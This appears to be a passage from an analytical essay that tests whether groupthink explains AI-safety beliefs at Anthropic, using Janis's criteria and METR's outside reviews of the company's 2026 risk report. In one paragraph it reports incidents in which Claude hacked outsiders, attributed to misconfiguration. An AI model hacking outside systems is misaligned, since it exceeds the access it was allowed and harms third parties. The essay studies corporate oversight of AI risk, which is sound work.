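| Cohesion | Supported | Staff call themselves "Ants" and feel they share a mission to protect humanity |
| Insulation | Contradicted | Outside evaluators have examined internal data, and staff argue with critics in public |
| Directive leader | Supported | Amodei promotes his views in essays, memos and regular talks |
| No methodical procedure | Contradicted | The company writes risk reports and sets warning thresholds in advance |
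| Similar backgrounds and ideology | Supported | Most early employees came from the AI safety community |
| Outside threat and little hope of a better solution | Supported | Staff fear that less careful rivals will build powerful AI first |
| Temporarily low self-esteem | Unknown | Little is known about how members felt before any particular decision |

| Symptom | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
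| Illusion of invulnerability | Contradicted | Leaders give high odds of disaster and plan for one |
| Belief in the group's morality | Supported | A former employee says staff thought it responsible to acquire power |
| Collective rationalisation | Supported, weakly | Zarkesh describes shared excuses for staying ahead |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Supported | Distrust of Sam Altman helped to unite the founders |
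| Self-censorship | Contradicted for senior researchers, unknown for others | Hubinger and Marks criticised the company's methods in public |
| Illusion of unanimity | Contradicted | Staff disagree openly about the danger |
| Direct pressure on dissenters | Unknown | Some former employees fear retaliation, which does not show that it happened |
| Mindguards | Unknown | There is no public record of who filters what reaches Amodei |

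Cohesion at Anthropic seems to come mainly from a shared mission, whereas Janis stressed amiability and team spirit. It may also be weakening, since Nolan's sources thought growth had strained the culture. The evidence that employees had similar ideologies is strongest for the early years, since Nolan reports that many of the first employees were effective altruists. The Post found that even candidates for back-office jobs had to pass the culture interview.

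Amodei fits the description of a directive leader, which is one of the conditions that groupthink theory says make groupthink more likely. In experiments, directive leaders reliably narrow discussion. But Amodei has mostly directed people towards worry about AI. In a 2022 memo that the Post found in court records, he put the chance that very capable AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30 percent.

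The same memo counts against an illusion of invulnerability. So does Curi's report, relayed by Herbst, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios and it treated none as inevitable. Janis's overconfident groups seldom planned for failure. But a company could plan for the political consequences of a disaster and still underestimate its own part in causing it.

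The evidence on rationalisation is mixed. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as a sign of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better, and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. The letter looks like an attempt to explain away a warning, but a group affected by groupthink would be expected to stand by such an explanation.

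The founders' view of Altman is the best evidence of stereotyping. 赵, in *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它*, cites someone who was often in contact with the founders at the time and recalled grown adults saying that Altman would bring about the end of the world. Fear of him became a rallying cry. According to 凤凰网, staff have joked that Amodei suffers from a "derangement syndrome" about Altman. But a low opinion of a rival is a stereotype only if it goes beyond the evidence, and the founders had worked with Altman for years.

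Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at AI developers since 2023, so people who follow the news are unlikely to think the industry is unanimous. It is harder to rule out that junior staff keep quiet about their doubts. The former employees in the Post's report asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, and Vendrov kept some doubts to himself in 2022 and 2023.

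Four of the seven antecedents and three of the eight symptoms therefore have some support, which is well short of Janis's "practically all the symptoms". Another reader could easily reach different verdicts on some of these. Two specialists who read the same report on the Challenger launch disagreed about three symptoms. The verdicts on invulnerability and unanimity are harder to dispute, because so many people have expressed alarm under their own names.

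Which symptoms have support is more informative than how many do. All three supported symptoms concern how Anthropic compares with outsiders, whom its staff see as less responsible, and they fit the belief that Anthropic should lead. The evidence is strongest against the symptoms that fit unjustified confidence about alignment, especially invulnerability.

### Five thousand employees or seven founders

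There is also a good case against applying this checklist to a whole company. Janis wrote about small groups making stressful decisions, such as the five men he studied in the Watergate cover-up. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, and a typical one has worked with very few of the others. They do not meet as a group to choose between options, and no single decision would reveal the defects that Janis described. At most they share a climate of opinion, which was the subject of Whyte's 1952 article.

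A defender of the diagnosis could reply that a much smaller group makes the decisions. *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that seven founders control 50.1% of the company's votes through a single special share. They are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, who together form only 21 pairs. All seven left OpenAI, mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology.

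The antecedents fit this group better than they fit the workforce. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei rarely listens to opinions from outside his core circle, and that some investors complained he ignored experienced technology executives even about serious threats, such as the company's conflict with the Pentagon. When a director proposed a publicity campaign about AI's benefits, such as drug discovery, he rejected it on the spot because he thought the stakes this time were more existential. This is some evidence of insulation, but the advice concerned politics and public relations, and a chief executive can ignore such advice while listening carefully to critics of his alignment research.

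The symptoms are harder to check, because self-censorship, mindguards, an illusion of unanimity and pressure on dissenters all occur among the members, and there are no public minutes of the founders' meetings. The founders have enough votes to decide together, but that doesn't establish that they do. The evidence against an illusion of invulnerability also applies to them, because Amodei has publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at about 25%. That estimate fits poorly with 't Hart's collective overoptimism, which describes people who expect to succeed.

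Anthropic's decision to loosen its safety policy is the most promising one to investigate. According to 虎嗅网, the company promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models that posed catastrophic risks, but a later version of the policy dropped the firm commitment. Kaplan said that stopping training would not help, and Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, acknowledged that he had pushed for the change. Dario Amodei defended the change to a critic as necessary for flexibility.

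This decision has much of what Janis looked for: a small group, high stakes, pressure from rivals and a commitment that had become inconvenient. All of this would also be true if the founders had considered every alternative and correctly concluded that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know who objected, which other options the founders compared and whether they asked anyone who was likely to disagree.

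### What each explanation predicts

Groupthink can be plausible without being the best explanation. Its rivals make different predictions about what employees believed before they were hired, how their views changed at the company, whether they say the same in private and what happens when they leave. The table below gives these predictions for a belief that favours the company, such as confidence in its methods or in its right to lead.

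| Explanation | Before hiring | After joining | Private and public views | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Varied, or somewhat alike | Views move towards those of the leader and colleagues | Members hide doubts from colleagues, or no longer have any | Hidden doubts come out quickly, but sincere beliefs fade slowly |
| Sorting | Already favourable | Little change | The same | Little change, since doubts came before the departure |
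| Motivated reasoning from pay and purpose | Varied | Confidence grows as people have more to lose | The same, because people believe it | Confidence falls as the stake disappears |
| Restricted information | Varied | Views follow what each person's own team can see | The same, but teams differ | Views change when people learn what others knew |
| Social identity | Varied | Confidence grows with attachment to the company | Franker inside than in front of outsiders | People become more critical as the attachment fades |
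| Optimism that the evidence warrants | Like those of other informed people | Confidence grows as people see inside evidence | The same, apart from trade secrets | Little change |

Under the restricted information explanation, employees are optimistic because they lack some of the relevant facts, as in a hidden profile. This could happen without deliberate secrecy. An engineer who knows her own safety project is going badly may assume that other teams are doing better, while people on those teams assume that hers is.

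These are tendencies, and some people will fit more than one row. For example, someone may join because she already trusts the company, then grow more attached to it and acquire shares.

### How the reported facts fit

The evidence about people's views before hiring favours sorting, though apparently in different directions at the two companies. Anthropic recruited heavily among people who already feared AI, while the OpenAI employee on LessWrong described worried people avoiding OpenAI. This would explain why Coxon, who worked at both, thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks better. Groupthink theory is also consistent with these facts, because similar ideology is one of the antecedents of groupthink. But if people already agreed when they arrived, groupthink would explain less of their agreement.

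There is hardly any evidence about how people changed after joining, because collecting it would require repeated surveys of the same employees, and nobody has published any. Vendrov's account of suppressing his doubts at Anthropic fits groupthink, but it fits sensible deference to more capable colleagues just as well, since he thought they were brilliant and distrusted his own theories.

Coxon reported that senior people spoke frankly about their fears to colleagues but softened their language for outsiders such as the press. Social identity theory predicts this pattern, and the experiments on loyal dissent found something similar. In the form of groupthink where members comply without being persuaded, they would have hidden their doubts from one another too. But any company's lawyers would also advise softer language in public, so the pattern favours social identity only slightly.

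When people change their minds after leaving a developer, groupthink, motivated reasoning, social identity and restricted information all predict the change equally well. Zarkesh recognised the motivated reasoning about rivals only after resigning from Anthropic. By then Zarkesh no longer had colleagues to agree with, a career there to protect or the same attachment to the company, and had new sources of information. Coxon's case is more useful because his worries came before his departure and helped to cause it, as sorting predicts for people who leave.

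Insiders' optimism may also be justified, since they have better information about what the models can do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that staff work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. If this evidence justified optimism about alignment, the people with the most access should be the least worried. But Marks reported that concern generally rises with seniority, and the insiders who spoke to Axios in November were afraid of the unreleased models in particular. Warranted optimism is therefore a poor explanation for the companies as a whole in late 2026. Someone like Leike may still have good technical reasons to think the problem is solvable, even though the present models are alarming.

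The restricted-information explanation is also weakened by the fact that Anthropic makes its most capable models available to most employees before release (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so a typical employee can see what the models can do. But employees may know much less about failed safety tests or the executives' plans.

Comparing companies would help assess the belief that one's own company should lead. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think theirs would use power better than whoever would replace it. Several of them could be right if they are all better than some reckless newcomer. But only one company can be the safest, so if staff at three companies each believe theirs is, at least two groups are mistaken. The evidence cannot warrant all three beliefs, but sorting, motivated reasoning, social identity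 and groupthink could each produce them.

Anthropic's flotation could have provided a better test. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day of trading, and Nolan reported nine days later that it had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Employees with shares lost a large part of their paper wealth. If pay drives their confidence, it should have weakened among those who owned the most stock, even though nothing had changed in their teams. A confidential survey before and after could have checked this. The same survey could be repeated as employees sell their shares and have less money at stake in the company.

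So the public evidence modestly favors sorting as an explanation of who works at each company. It cannot show whether motivated reasoning or social identity better explains why staff think their own company should lead, and it gives little reason to prefer groupthink to either.

### Remedies and outside review

Each diagnosis calls for something different:

- **Groupthink:** Leaders should hold back their own preferences until others have spoken, and separate groups should work on the same question.
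- **Sorting:** Outside reviewers should examine the company's reasoning, because a better-run meeting cannot produce an objection that would not occur to anyone in the room.
- **Motivated reasoning:** People whose wealth and reputation do not depend on going ahead should make the decision, or at least be able to block it.
- **Restricted information:** Teams should share their evidence, including failed tests, before anyone proposes a conclusion.
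- **Social identity:** Managers should present criticism as a way to protect the company's mission, and ask for it before the company's reputation is at stake.
- **Warranted optimism:** The company should publish enough evidence for outsiders to check it.

The wrong remedy may do nothing or make matters worse. An impartial chief executive would make little difference in a company whose staff already agreed with each other before they joined. If staff are protecting the company's image, they may treat an outside reviewer as an enemy, as Turner and colleagues warned.

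Anthropic provides a recent example of outside review. Its August 2026 risk report considered how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because AI that can improve itself may develop faster than people can make it safe. Anthropic had chosen a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold. It judged that it had not reached this threshold, but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

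METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models, read a private version of the report, which Brinsa compares with the public one. Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up progress but had not yet doubled its pace. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two times, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

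METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold.

METR's own estimate was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The bigger problem is that Anthropic's public wording gave readers little idea how close the company was to its own threshold.

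As far as anyone can tell, this was not groupthink. Anthropic's staff had written down the uncertainty, and they disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Better meetings would not have helped much, because the public report left out some of the doubt recorded in the private one. Outside review worked here because METR could read both reports, regardless of what its staff believed about alignment.

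Independent judgement was useful too. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls didn't measure how fast the company's models improve, and METR gave them little weight. But they show how misleading it could be to judge the pace of research by how productive people feel.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. McCandlish, the founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic, although METR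 has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

Anthropic had even more formal power over another review of the same report. This review covered the danger of misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

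METR had also challenged the company before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Outside reviewers can repeatedly question a company's reasoning but cannot make the company correct it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time.
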